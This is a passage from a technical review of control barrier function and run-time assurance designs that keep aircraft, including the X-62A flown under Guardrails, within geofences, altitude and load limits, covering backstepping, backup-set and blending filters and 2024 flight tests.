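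The missing roll rate matters more at a vertical fence. In level flight with the wings level, pitching accelerates the aircraft only vertically, so only braking can keep it from crossing the fence. The filter therefore stopped the simulated aircraft in front of the fence. The proof still holds for the model, since the aircraft never crosses.

The extended barrier is also wrong for a turn because the distance it requires grows in proportion to the closing speed, whereas the room needed for a level turn depends on how far the aircraft has to turn. The figures below are for 160 m/s and exclude the fence buffer. The turn figures assume that the aircraft can bank to 60 degrees instantly.

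| Angle between course and fence | Room for a turn at 60° of bank | Distance at which h_e reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1,500 m | 1,600 m |
| 30° | 200 m | 800 m |
| 14° | 45 m | 390 m |

The two distances nearly agree for a head-on approach, but only because of the particular speed and γ_p. At shallow angles, the barrier requires four to nine times as much distance as the turn. If the other constant in the barrier condition is also 0.1 and the desired acceleration is zero, the filter starts to act at twice the distance in the last column. The extra distance would affect missions that follow a border closely.

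### Bringing in the roll rate by backstepping

Backstepping is a method from control theory for systems in which a command acts through an intermediate quantity. The designer first finds a safe value for the intermediate quantity, as if it could be commanded directly, and then chooses the real command to bring the quantity to that value. For an airplane, the intermediate quantity is the yaw rate and the real command is the roll rate.

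Molnar and colleagues build the barrier as follows.

1. Treat the aircraft's acceleration as a free command in three dimensions, with zero as the desired value. Apply the smoothed filter to the extended barrier to find a safe acceleration.
2. Take the part of the safe acceleration that lies along the wings and divide it by the speed. The result is the safe yaw rate ω_s.
3. Subtract a penalty for the gap between the safe yaw rate and the actual one:

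h_b = h_e − (ω_s − ω)²/(2μ)

The actual yaw rate depends on the bank angle, so the rate of change of h_b contains the roll rate. It also contains the rate of change of ω_s, so step 1 needs a smooth formula. Because h_b is never larger than h_e, an aircraft that keeps h_b nonnegative also keeps h_e and h nonnegative.

The method works because a suitable command is available whether or not the two yaw rates are equal. If they differ, rolling can reduce the difference and so raise h_b, except in the occasional attitude where rolling does not change the difference. If they are equal, the roll rate drops out of the condition, but the aircraft already has the safe acceleration along its wings, and A and Q can supply the other two components. By step 1, that combination satisfies the condition for the extended barrier.

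If the safe acceleration is horizontal, perpendicular to the flight path and of size a, this leads to the bank angle of an ordinary coordinated turn with that acceleration. When the aircraft banks by φ toward that side, the component of the acceleration along the wings is a cos φ, so the safe yaw rate is (a/V) cos φ. The actual yaw rate in level flight is (g/V) sin φ. The two match when tan φ = a/g, which gives a bank angle of 45 degrees for a sideways acceleration of 1 g.

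With the wings still level at 160 m/s, the gap in that example is 0.061 radians per second. The simulations used μ = 0.0001, so the gap lowers the barrier by about 19 meters, and this reduction disappears as the aircraft rolls to 45 degrees. The effect of adding the roll rate is therefore small next to the hundreds of meters in the table. But h_b is built on h_e, so it also has h_e's excess distance at shallow angles.

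The simulation for this barrier added two vertical fence planes to the same intruder encounter. The planes meet 11.9 km ahead on the original course, at angles of 14 and 27 degrees to it. The filter made the aircraft accelerate, pitch up and turn left, away from the intruder. Later it made the aircraft turn right and fly parallel to the fence. The filter never stopped intervening, because the desired path led through the fence. The safety functions for the intruder and both planes stayed nonnegative throughout.

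Those shallow fences don't cover a perpendicular approach. If an aircraft flies exactly perpendicular to a vertical fence with its wings level, the safe acceleration points straight backward. None of it lies along the wings, so the safe yaw rate is zero and the filter brakes without rolling, just as it does with the extended barrier. The barrier favors neither a left nor a right turn. Any small heading error would make one direction preferable, although braking would probably still make up much of the early correction. Engineers would need to simulate approaches close to 90 degrees before using this barrier near a fence.

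### Merging before backstepping

Differentiating ω_s takes a lot of algebra, so Molnar and colleagues merge the extended barriers first and then apply backstepping once. They use the smooth minimum, whose extra margin reaches 157 meters only where all three barrier values are equal. This extra margin is 99 meters with two equal barriers and a distant third, and about 4 meters with two barriers that differ by 500 meters. It therefore removes almost no airspace around a single fence far from everything else. Most of the lost airspace is near corners and where an intruder comes close to a fence. A larger κ would recover some of it, but the sharper transitions would tend to produce more abrupt roll commands because backstepping differentiates the merged barrier again.

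The smooth minimum suits airspace where the aircraft must be on the correct side of every plane. Some airspace has a forbidden corner that juts into it, and there the aircraft only has to be on the correct side of one plane or the other. For such shapes, the paper gives a smooth maximum:

h = (1/κ) ln(e^(κh₁) + e^(κh₂))

This formula overestimates the true maximum by up to ln 2/κ, so with the same κ it could still be positive when the aircraft is 99 meters inside the forbidden corner. A designer would have to subtract ln 2/κ from its value to be safe. The simulations use only the smooth minimum.

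### Filtering a velocity command instead

The remaining design avoids the algebra by filtering a velocity command and leaving the aircraft's existing flight controller to work out the thrust, pitch and roll. The velocity appears directly in the rate of change of h, so the plain distance functions can serve as barriers. Molnar and colleagues call this version model-free because the filter's formula contains no equations for the aircraft. The safe velocity v_s has to satisfy

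ḣ(v_s) ≥ −γ_p h + σ‖∇h‖²

The σ term allows for tracking errors, because the aircraft cannot change velocity instantly. For a single fence, the gradient has length one, and the condition limits the closing speed to γ_p h − σ. With σ = 3 m/s and γ_p = 0.1 per second, the permitted closing speed reaches zero 30 meters before the buffer.

The proof needs a measure E of the tracking error. E must be at least half the squared difference between the safe and actual velocities, and the flight controller must make it decay at least as fast as e^(−λt). The aircraft then stays safe if γ_p is less than λ and if, at the start,

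h ≥ E/(2σ(λ − γ_p))

The condition γ_p < λ requires the tracking error to die out (at the rate λ) faster than the aircraft may use up its margin (at the rate γ_p). An error that lasted longer than the margin could carry the aircraft over the fence. With the λ of 0.2 per second used in the simulations, an initial velocity error of 10 m/s requires at least 83 meters of margin, and an error of 20 m/s at least 333 meters. Doubling σ would halve both figures but double the 30-meter standoff.

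The central step of the proof is short. The tracking error can reduce the rate of change of h by at most ‖∇h‖√(2E). Against this, the reserve contributes σ‖∇h‖², and the decay of the error contributes E/(2σ). What remains is

σ‖∇h‖² − ‖∇h‖√(2E) + E/(2σ) = (√σ‖∇h‖ − √(E/(2σ)))²

A square is never negative, so the reserve is always sufficient.

In the scenario with one intruder and two fence planes, this filter kept the aircraft safe by slowing and turning it. The aircraft did not climb, because it was at the same altitude as the intruder and the filter's formula has no gravity term to favor going up or down. The roll, pitch and acceleration commands were larger than with the backstepping barrier. Molnar and colleagues found it hard to tune the filter so that the safe velocity was easy to follow.

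The guarantee still depends indirectly on a model, because the proof that the flight controller tracks velocities well enough uses the same seven-state model, again without limits on the commands. If a neural network issues velocity commands to a conventional autopilot, the filter can sit between them, and engineers can analyze the autopilot. If the network itself turns velocity commands into roll and pitch rates, engineers would have to prove that the network tracks at the rate λ, which is the kind of proof RTA is supposed to make unnecessary.

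### A trained network on a model of the X-62A

In all these simulations, the aircraft obeyed the same equations as the filter's model. Molnar and colleagues also ran the backstepping filter on a more realistic simulation of the X-62A, which combines many linear models with time delays. These models are based on flight test data, and each is valid around one flight condition. The simulation covers the aircraft's full rotational motion, which the filter's model leaves out.

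A neural network trained by reinforcement learning supplied the desired commands for the throttle lever, roll rate and load factor to hold a given altitude, heading and speed with the wings level. Software converted these commands into the acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate that the filter uses, and converted the filter's safe commands back. The aircraft started out flying toward another aircraft, and the filter produced an evasive maneuver that kept them apart.

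The run shows that a filter built on seven simple equations can work on an aircraft whose motion does not exactly match them. It tested only collision avoidance, with no geofence, and the network was flying straight and level, which is about the mildest behavior for a filter to handle.

A larger gap is that the filter contains no limits on angle of attack, sideslip, load factor, rotation rates, speed or control-surface movement. The simulation monitored all of these and ended if the aircraft exceeded any limit. The researchers adjusted the filter's parameters until the aircraft completed the maneuver within the limits. A faster intruder or a later warning could require stronger commands, and the proof does not guarantee that the aircraft could carry them out. The paper says that simply capping the commands would lose the formal guarantee.

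A maneuvering intruder is also difficult to handle because the extended barrier's rate of change depends on the intruder's acceleration, which may not be available from its position reports. In the seven-state simulations, the intruder flew straight at constant speed, so its acceleration was zero.

### Later barriers for aircraft

*Safe Receding-Horizon Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Using Constrained Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Arenas-Uribe, Gutierrez and Hoagg, 2026) adds several of the missing limits, with barriers for roll angle, flight-path angle, altitude, fences, obstacles, and minimum and maximum airspeed. The minimum airspeed rules out stopping at a fence. To account for uncertain wind, the method uses a bound on the error of the wind estimate to compute an airspeed barrier that is never larger than the true one.

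For fences and obstacles, however, they use extended barriers without backstepping, so the roll rate enters the safety condition only through the limits on roll angle. The aircraft turns mainly because the controller plans ahead. At each update, it looks ten seconds ahead and chooses commands that bring the aircraft toward its goal efficiently while satisfying the safety condition along the way. The proof assumes that commands are unlimited and that some command always affects the barrier on the edge of the merged safe set.

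Under the simulation settings, but ignoring wind, an aircraft flying straight at a fence at 20 m/s reaches the edge of the extended barrier's safe set only 10 meters from the fence. Its turn radius at the maximum roll angle of 50 degrees is 34 meters, so it could not turn away in time. If it neither turned nor climbed, it would have to brake at 40 m/s², or about 4 g.

Across 16 combinations of start and goal, the planning controller and an ordinary closest-command filter behind a simple controller that steered toward the goal both reached every goal. The planning controller's peak correction was smaller on average (3.7 against 4.7 in the paper's combined units), but it used more control effort. A closest-command filter behind a planner that ignored the constraints reached 12 goals, and on the other four runs the aircraft circled near the goal. Planning ahead brought only a modest benefit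 in this test. The minimum airspeed was 2 m/s, so the test provides little evidence about a jet that has to keep moving fast.

A design proven to keep its commands within limits already existed, but for easier constraints. The design in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (Squires, Odom and Kira, 2025) keeps an aircraft's speed and pitch angle within limits and its altitude above a minimum. It commands thrust, load factor and bank angle. The proof uses one command known to be safe, which levels the wings, sets the thrust to hold the speed, and pulls up gently if the nose is low. If the engine can hold any permitted speed at any permitted pitch angle, this command always stays within the command limits and satisfies all the safety conditions at once.

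Squires and colleagues use a discrete-time model in which drag grows with the square of the load factor. As a result, the permitted commands no longer form a half-space, and finding the one closest to the desired command is generally too slow to do in flight. They tried two alternatives: searching along the line between the desired command and a known safe one, and using the safe one directly. Neither led to a safety violation in simulation. However, the design does not cover fences or intruders, and a wings-level pull-up would not keep an aircraft from crossing a vertical fence.

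The ground is also a boundary, and an aircraft can avoid it by pulling up. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) uses a barrier related to the extended barrier and adjusts it to the flight conditions so that it does not intervene too early. A separate set of barriers then checks the resulting commands against the aircraft's limits. The system avoided the ground in 99.88 percent of simulated cases, without unnecessary activations. This is a good result, but it is a measured rate rather than a guarantee, and it implies about one failure in 830 cases.

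In *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026), Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues protect against stall and excessive load factor with a barrier built on a model of the aircraft together with its flight controller. They are concerned that a filter placed directly on the control inputs can change how the controlled aircraft responds, and so weaken robustness guarantees that engineers established without the filter. Like the velocity filter of Molnar and colleagues, their design leaves the control law unchanged, which makes it easier to add to an existing aircraft.

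Designs that enforce a geofence under hard command limits specify the turn in advance. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025), a backup maneuver banks the simulated aircraft into a circle, with the roll rate limited to 90 degrees per second and the load factor to between −1 and 4. Singletary and colleagues also use a backup maneuver, and they started their geofence test on the X-62A with the aircraft flying perpendicular to the fence. A preset turn determines whether the aircraft goes left or right, which the backstepping barrier cannot do when the aircraft is perpendicular to the fence.

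## What if the aircraft cannot fly the safe command?

The barrier condition can require more than the aircraft can do. In the braking example, a filter that turned on 1,500 meters from the fence at 100 m/s needed 5 m/s² of braking. If the aircraft can brake at only 3 m/s², none of its commands satisfies the condition, and the quadratic program is infeasible, meaning it has no solution.

In that state, the vehicle can no longer avoid crossing the fence. Stopping from 100 m/s at 3 m/s² takes 1,667 meters, so it will cross at about 32 m/s even if it brakes fully. But a program can also become infeasible while the vehicle can still stop in time. At 1,700 meters from the fence, the same vehicle could stop with 33 meters to spare. The barrier condition requires exactly 3 m/s² of braking at that point and more an instant later, even if the vehicle brakes fully.

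The problem arises because the barrier ignores the input limits. *SafeSpace* (2026) gives the stricter definition of a CBF for limited inputs. In every state of the safe set, at least one command within the limits must satisfy the barrier condition. In the braking example, the required braking on the edge of the safe set is a tenth of the speed per second. Only 3 m/s² of braking is available, so the barrier meets the stricter definition only at speeds up to 30 m/s.

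### Clipping and relaxing

The simplest fix is to clip the filter's output at the limit. Suppose the filter turns on 1,700 meters from the fence at 100 m/s, with a desired acceleration of zero and braking clipped at 3 m/s². The vehicle brakes fully for about 27 seconds, which slows it to 20 m/s at 100 meters from the fence. After that, the barrier condition requires less than 3 m/s², so the filter eases the brakes, and ten seconds later the vehicle crosses the fence at 3.7 m/s. Holding the brakes on would have stopped it in time. The filter eased them because clipping had let the barrier function fall to −100 meters, and from a negative value the condition requires only a gradual recovery.

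With several commands, clipping can cause a violation even when a safe combination within the limits exists, as in the earlier example with a limit of 0.5 on u₁. Smooth clipping also changes commands that are already within the limits. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues lists the hyperbolic tangent as one smooth clipping function. With limits of ±1, it reduces a command of 0.9 to 0.72, so the aircraft gets less than the filter computed.

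Writing the limits into the quadratic program avoids these errors as long as the program has a solution. To make sure that it always has one, a designer can relax the safety condition with a slack variable δ and penalize its use:

minimize ‖u − u_des‖² + pδ² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) − δ, with u within its limits

The relaxed program treats the safety condition as a preference, and with a penalty of this form it uses some slack even when it does not have to. At 1,800 meters and 100 m/s, the original condition requires 2 m/s² of braking, which is within the limit of 3. In the units of the example, the relaxed program brakes at 1.98 m/s² if p = 1 and at only 1 m/s² if p = 0.01. A very large p brings the answer close to the original filter's where a solution exists, but in an infeasible state the aircraft still violates the condition. Molnar and colleagues note that clipping and relaxing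 both give up the formal guarantee.

### The backup set method

A better approach is to build the safe set from a maneuver that the aircraft can certainly fly. Gurriet, Mote, Ames and Feron introduced this backup set method in 2018.

1. Before the flight, the designers choose a backup maneuver that respects the input limits. They also choose a backup set, a small set of states in which the maneuver keeps the aircraft within its constraints forever.
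2. At each control step, the RTA module simulates the backup maneuver from the present state over a horizon of T seconds.
3. The module finds the smallest value of the safety function h along the simulated path and checks whether the path ends in the backup set.
4. If the path breaks no constraint and ends in the backup set, the present state is safe.

Let x_b(τ) be the simulated state τ seconds ahead, and let h_b be a function that is zero or positive in the backup set. The result of the check is a single number:

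h_I(x) = min{ smallest h(x_b(τ)) for 0 ≤ τ ≤ T, h_b(x_b(T)) }

The implicit safe set contains every state with h_I(x) ≥ 0. It is "implicit" because no one writes a formula for its boundary. Instead, the module runs the simulation to check whether a state belongs to the set.

The aircraft can stay in this set by flying the backup maneuver. Suppose it starts in the set and flies the maneuver for one second. Its new state lies on the path that the module has already simulated. The remaining T − 1 seconds of that path break no constraint and end in the backup set, and the maneuver then keeps the aircraft in the backup set for the final second. The new state therefore passes the same test. The same argument works for any length of time, so the set is forward invariant under the backup maneuver and therefore control invariant within the input limits.

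Clipping does no harm inside the backup maneuver because the simulation accounts for it. If the maneuver needs a higher roll rate than the aircraft can produce, the simulation uses the clipped rate. The simulated turn is then wider, so the module classifies more states as unsafe. In the more technical terms of *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the filter inherits its feasibility from the backup controller.

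A longer horizon takes more computing, but it can only enlarge the implicit safe set, because an aircraft that reaches the backup set within 20 seconds is still in it after 30. The safe set excludes states from which only a maneuver other than the backup would save the aircraft, so a poorly chosen backup maneuver keeps the aircraft out of airspace it could safely use. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) says the method's main difficulty is finding a valid pair of backup set and backup maneuver.

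### A level half-turn as the backup

For the X-62A, Singletary and colleagues chose a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever is shorter. Staying level keeps the aircraft between an altitude floor and ceiling, and turning around takes it away from a fence.

In a steady level turn at bank angle φ, the load factor is 1/cos φ. At 160 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the load factor is therefore 2, and half a turn at about 6 degrees per second takes 30 seconds. The aircraft covers 4.7 km along the arc and ends up 3 km to the side of its original course. The bank angle has a large effect on the room and time needed:

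| Bank angle | Load factor | Turn radius | Time for 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.4 | 2,610 m | 51 s |
| 60° | 2.0 | 1,507 m | 30 s |
| 75° | 3.9 | 699 m | 14 s |

These figures exclude the time needed to roll into the turn, which the simulation includes. A steep backup turn gives the network more airspace, but a pilot on board has to tolerate the load factor. Singletary and colleagues tuned their maneuver partly using pilots' opinions of how it felt.

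The horizon T has to be long enough for the maneuver to finish. With T = 20 seconds and 60 degrees of bank, the simulated aircraft would turn only about 120 degrees. If the backup set required a 180-degree turn, the module would then classify even a state far from any fence as unsafe.

In the X-62A design, the backup set contains the states in which the half-turn is complete. The aircraft then rolls level and flies away, which is safe forever if there is only one straight fence. Inside a closed area, it would eventually reach the opposite side. A loiter circle avoids this if the whole circle fits inside the area.

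*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* proves the loiter case for a single fence. The backup set contains steady level circles whose centers are more than one turn radius from the fence. The center of a steady circle does not move, so an aircraft on one never reaches the fence. At the simulated 200 m/s and 45 degrees of bank, the radius is about 4.1 km. The proof requires the exact bank angle, altitude and load factor, which a real maneuver only approaches. For practical use, the paper suggests a backup set with small tolerances, but the proof covers only the exact set.

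### Finding the closest command

Given the safe set, the filter still has to choose a command. One option is to keep the quadratic program and apply a barrier condition to every point on the simulated path. Changing the present command shifts the present state slightly, and with it the whole simulated path. The program picks the closest command for which no point on the path loses its margin too fast.

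The program always has a solution if the designers choose suitable functions α. If the aircraft flies the backup maneuver, it moves along the path it has already simulated, so the backup command satisfies all the conditions. The program may find a much smaller correction than switching to the backup command.

Calculating how the path shifts takes a lot of computation. For an aircraft model with eight states, each of the eight future values can depend on each of the eight present values, which gives 64 sensitivities, each with its own differential equation. The path itself adds eight more equations, so the module has to solve 72 over the whole horizon at every control step. If it checks a 30-second path at 0.1-second intervals, the quadratic program also has about 300 safety conditions.

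At 160 m/s the aircraft moves 16 meters between checks 0.1 seconds apart, so the checks could miss a violation between them. Every point on the path is within 8 meters of a checked point, so adding an 8-meter buffer to a fixed fence ensures that the checks catch any such violation.

A designer might use h_I itself as the barrier, replacing the hundreds of conditions with one. Because h_I is a minimum, it has kinks, so *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) replaces it with a smooth approximation. Llanes and Coogan also use a smoothed minimum in *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability*, which presents software that keeps a quadrotor away from obstacles. Their module solves a quadratic program with hard limits on the commands. Whenever the program is infeasible, the module sends the backup command, which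 is much better than sending a clipped command because the module has already simulated where the backup command leads.

### Blending the two commands

Guardrails, the blending filter flown on the X-62A, needs no gradients. With u_b as the backup command, it sends:

u_safe = (1 − λ)u_des + λu_b, with λ = exp(−β max(0, h_I(x)))

The weight λ is the backup's share of the command, and the constant β determines how close to the edge of the safe set the backup takes over. In this example, β is 0.005 per meter and h_I is the distance that would be left to the fence after the backup turn. In the last column, the network commands a load factor of 1 and the backup commands 2.

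| Room left, h_I | Backup's share, λ | Load factor sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.007 | 1.01 |
| 500 m | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 250 m | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 100 m | 0.61 | 1.61 |
| 0 m | 1 | 2.00 |

On a head-on approach, 500 meters of remaining room means that the aircraft is still about 2,000 meters from the fence.

The safety proof depends only on the last row. To leave the safe set, the aircraft would have to pass through a state with h_I = 0. There λ is 1, so the aircraft flies the pure backup maneuver, which keeps it in the set. The values of λ farther inside the set affect how the flight feels but not its safety in the model.

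Input limits need no extra treatment as long as the set of permitted commands is convex, meaning that any blend of two permitted commands is also permitted. Separate limits on roll rate and load factor meet this condition. If the network and the backup both command roll rates between −90 and 90 degrees per second, every blend of their commands is also in that range. The network's commands must be within the limits before blending, and an existing clip on its output is enough to ensure this.

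For the eight-state aircraft model, the module simulates eight equations instead of 72, which greatly reduces the computation. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, ran an earlier version with a 13-state model on a 10-gram microcontroller, where each evaluation took about 0.35 milliseconds. They estimated that the quadratic program would usually need a desktop-class processor to run fast enough.

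Their work on drones also exposed two design problems. First, the backup maneuver must move the vehicle away from the boundary. If it only stopped the drone at the fence, λ would stay near 1 and the pilot could not fly it out again. Second, a single β does not suit all speeds, because a value that brakes gently at high speed makes the filter intervene too early at low speed. Singletary and colleagues solved this by dividing h_I by the speed toward the fence, which turns the remaining distance into a time. With 500 meters left, an aircraft closing at 160 m/s has about 3 seconds, and one closing at 40 m/s has 12.5 seconds. The X-62A version also measures its margin to a fence in time.

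### What blending gives up

A blended command is generally not the closest safe command. λ depends only on the aircraft's state, so the filter changes a harmless command by the same proportion as a dangerous one. Suppose an aircraft is flying along a vertical fence with 100 meters of room left, and the network commands it to pull up and climb. Climbing does not bring it closer to the fence, but the blended filter in the table would pass on only 39 percent of the network's command. A quadratic program could leave most of the pull-up intact. According to the drone study, gradients allow quick movement along the boundary, an advantage that is minor for geofencing but important for avoiding collisions.

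Blending can also cause oscillation when the desired command keeps pushing the aircraft toward the fence. The backup turns the aircraft away, h_I rises, λ falls, and the desired command pushes the aircraft back. In the geofence simulation in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, the aircraft stayed inside the fence, but its roll angle swung back and forth as λ alternated between 0 and 1. With the quadratic program, the aircraft flew smoothly along the fence.

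The drone study found the opposite in a simulated inverted pendulum. When the researchers tuned both filters for a fast approach to the boundary, only the quadratic program oscillated, which they attributed to numerical problems in the optimization. Ames co-wrote both papers, and the newer method performed better in each, so the results probably reflect tuning as much as the methods themselves.

*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* proposes a compromise called optimal interpolation, which still mixes the two commands but uses the smallest λ that satisfies the barrier conditions along the simulated path. If the desired command misses one condition by 3 units and the backup satisfies it with 1 to spare, the smallest sufficient λ is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The filter computes this fraction for every condition that the backup improves and uses the largest. Each evaluation requires solving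 24 differential equations: eight for the path, eight for the effect of the desired command on it, and eight for the effect of the backup command. In the simulated geofence test, this filter did not oscillate.

### When constraints conflict

When an aircraft is caught between an intruder and a geofence, the two barrier conditions can require opposite turns. This conflict cannot arise if the barriers have the control-sharing property, meaning that in every state that is safe under every barrier, at least one command satisfies all their conditions.

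Proofs of this property exist for special cases. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee it when each of several outputs has an upper and a lower limit. An altitude floor and ceiling fit that pattern, but avoiding an intruder near a geofence does not.

The backup set method avoids the question by testing a single maneuver against all constraints at once. If the simulated turn clears both the fence and the intruder, the backup command satisfies both constraints. However, relying on a single maneuver shrinks the safe set, sometimes more than necessary.

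For example, an aircraft is flying at 160 m/s parallel to a fence 300 meters to its left. An intruder is 1,000 meters to its right at the same altitude, speed and heading, and the required separation is 500 meters. A left half-turn would cross the fence. A right half-turn at 60 degrees of bank would pass about 360 meters from the intruder after ten seconds, assuming the aircraft banks instantly. Both turns fail the test, so the state is outside the safe set, even though both aircraft could fly straight ahead indefinitely without breaking a constraint.

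If the intruder appeared there unexpectedly and the half-turn were the module's only backup, the blending formula would set λ to 1 because h_I is negative, and the aircraft would fly the turn. A right turn would then cause a loss of separation that straight flight would have avoided.

Adding "hold this heading" as a second backup maneuver solves this case. A state is then safe if at least one maneuver passes the test, because the aircraft can fly that maneuver. *SafeSpace* develops a way to combine the safe sets of backup barriers. With blending, the designer must also keep the command from changing abruptly when the module switches from one backup maneuver to another.

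### Which constraint yields?

Designers should decide in advance which constraint an aircraft will break if it cannot satisfy them all. A collision is usually worse than crossing a geofence, but not if the geofence keeps the aircraft away from a mountain.

Slack variables can express such a ranking. Suppose avoiding an intruder requires a roll command of at least 2 and respecting a fence requires one of at most −1, in arbitrary units. With equal and very large penalties on the two slack variables, the relaxed program commands 0.5, which misses both requirements by 1.5. If the intruder penalty is 100 times larger than the fence penalty, the program commands 1.97, which is almost enough to avoid the intruder but misses the fence requirement by 2.97.

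Guardrails takes the minimum of the individual safety functions rather than ranking the constraints, so the constraint with the smallest value determines λ. The choice of units matters, because a margin of 5 seconds to a fence counts as smaller than a margin of 300 meters above the floor. Rescaling one of the functions leaves the safe set unchanged but changes when the filter intervenes and which constraint it responds to. Singletary and colleagues handle the load factor limit separately by clipping the load factor command, which in their model is enough to keep the load factor itself within limits.

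### Predicting the intruder

Unlike a geofence, an intruder moves during the 30-second backup turn, so the module has to simulate both aircraft. Its guarantee depends on the prediction of the intruder's path. Molnar and colleagues treat that path as known.

Suppose the module assumes an intruder will continue straight at 160 m/s, but the intruder immediately enters a level turn at 60 degrees of bank. The predicted position is off by about 200 meters after 5 seconds, 800 meters after 10 seconds and 5.7 km after 30 seconds. A buffer large enough for every such maneuver would close off a lot of airspace, while a smaller one guarantees separation only from intruders that behave roughly as predicted. An ordinary barrier needs only the intruder's current motion, but it does not check whether the aircraft can complete an escape maneuver.

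A loiter circle is also less reliably safe in traffic, because another aircraft can fly through it. The backup set then has to account for the other aircraft's future path. Singletary and colleagues leave collision avoidance with Guardrails to future work and say it would need an evasive backup maneuver.

### Switching, projection and blending

A small example shows how the designs differ. The desired command is (0, 0), the backup command is (3, 1), and the barrier condition is u₁ + u₂ ≥ 2. Assume for switching that the desired command would take the aircraft out of the safe set at the next step, and for blending that λ is 0.61. The last column gives the number of differential equations for an eight-state model.

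| Design | Command sent | Size of correction | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to the backup | (3, 1) | 3.2 | 8 |
| Projection by quadratic program | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 72 |
| Blending | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.9 | 8 |
| Optimal interpolation | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.6 | 24 |

If the network instead commands (2, 2), which already satisfies the condition, projection and interpolation leave it unchanged. Switching also does if the predicted next state is safe. Blending still changes it to (2.6, 1.4).

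Switching suits rare emergencies. Projection is attractive for a network that has to work close to a fence, provided the flight computer can solve the optimization problem in time. Blending takes as little computation as switching and makes the handover gradual, but it interferes with harmless commands near the edge of the safe set. Optimal interpolation looks promising in theory, but the evidence for it on an aircraft is one simulated scenario with a single fence, constant speed and a perfectly accurate model.

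For the X-62A, Singletary and colleagues chose blending because calculating the gradients requires too much computation for models with as many states as theirs.

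## What have flight tests shown?

Between September 9 and 20, 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. As far as they know, no one had flown a CBF-based filter on a full-size airplane before. Guardrails completed all 14 test points, including several in which pilots tried to push the aircraft through its limits. A human pilot, rather than a neural network, supplied the desired commands in every test. No test involved avoiding another aircraft.

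### Guardrails on the X-62A

The pilot's stick commanded a pitch rate and a roll rate. Software converted the pitch rate into a load factor, Guardrails blended the pilot's two commands with those of its backup turn, and the aircraft's control system carried out the blended commands. Guardrails did not control the airspeed, and its model left out wind.

The simplest test limited the load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick, requesting far more than 4 g. Guardrails clipped the request to 4 g, but the measured load factor still exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g.

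The overshoot occurs because the model simplifies the aircraft's response. It treats the load factor as a first-order lag, which approaches the commanded value and never passes it. As a rough illustration of a more complicated response, a second-order system with a damping ratio of 0.7 overshoots a sudden change by about 4.6 percent of the change, so a jump from 1 g to 4 g would peak at about 4.14 g. Clipping the command at 3.86 g would keep that peak just below 4 g. Singletary and colleagues mention both a margin of this kind and a better actuator model as remedies.

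The altitude test used a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the aircraft started just under 21,000 feet. The pilot tried to force the aircraft up through the ceiling and then down through the floor, but it stayed between them. When the pilot steered away from a limit, the backup's share of the command, λ, fell quickly, so Guardrails did not hold the aircraft at the boundary.

In this test λ never reached 1. The researchers count this as a success because they wanted the pilot to keep some control at all times. But λ is 1 only at the edge of the safe set or beyond it, so the aircraft never entered the states where the safety proof requires the backup to take over completely.

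The geofence test came closer to those states. The aircraft flew straight at the fence. After about 25 seconds, the filter's commands began to differ clearly from the pilot's, and the aircraft banked until it was flying parallel to the fence. From about 35 to 60 seconds, the pilot commanded aggressive rolls toward the fence. With λ close to 1, Guardrails sent the aircraft much smaller roll rates, and it stayed parallel. This stretch is probably the most relevant part of the campaign for a filter that has to contain an unpredictable controller.

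Later tests combined the constraints. In one, the pilot flew toward the fence with the nose about five degrees down, so that the aircraft would approach the fence and the altitude floor at once. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g, which turned it away from the fence and kept it above the floor.

In two tests, Guardrails enforced the fence, the altitude floor and the load factor limits together. In the first, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees to fly along the fence while the pilot tried to roll toward it. The pilot then flew away, turned back hard with the nose dropping, and reached the fence and the floor at the same time. When the pilot pulled up, Guardrails allowed the climb but capped the commanded load factor at 4 g. A level turn at 75 degrees of bank already takes 3.9 g, so the cap left very little margin. In the second test, the pilot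 repeatedly tried to exceed the limits for ten minutes, and the aircraft crossed neither the fence nor the floor.

### What the success rate leaves out

Guardrails kept the aircraft within the geofence and altitude limits in every test, but the load factor slightly exceeded its limit in the dedicated test and in both tests with all three constraints. Singletary and colleagues still report a success rate of 100 percent and write that Guardrails satisfied the constraints in all tests. The excess was a fraction of a g, which is harmless at a limit of 4 g. But the model allowed no overshoot, so the tests show that a guarantee that holds for the model can fail on the aircraft.

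The altitude test also exposed a problem with the blending. While the pilot kept pushing toward the floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down for nearly a minute as λ rose and fell. The researchers decided against using a sharper blending function or a stronger backup maneuver, either of which would reduce the bouncing but take control away from the pilot near the boundary.

Guardrails also intervened relatively far from the floor, although recovering from a shallow dive takes little altitude. At 160 m/s and five degrees nose down, a 2 g pull-up levels the aircraft after it loses about 10 meters, plus about 14 meters for each second the load factor takes to build up. Much of the early intervention therefore probably comes from the choice of backup maneuver and blending function, and Singletary and colleagues name both as things to improve.

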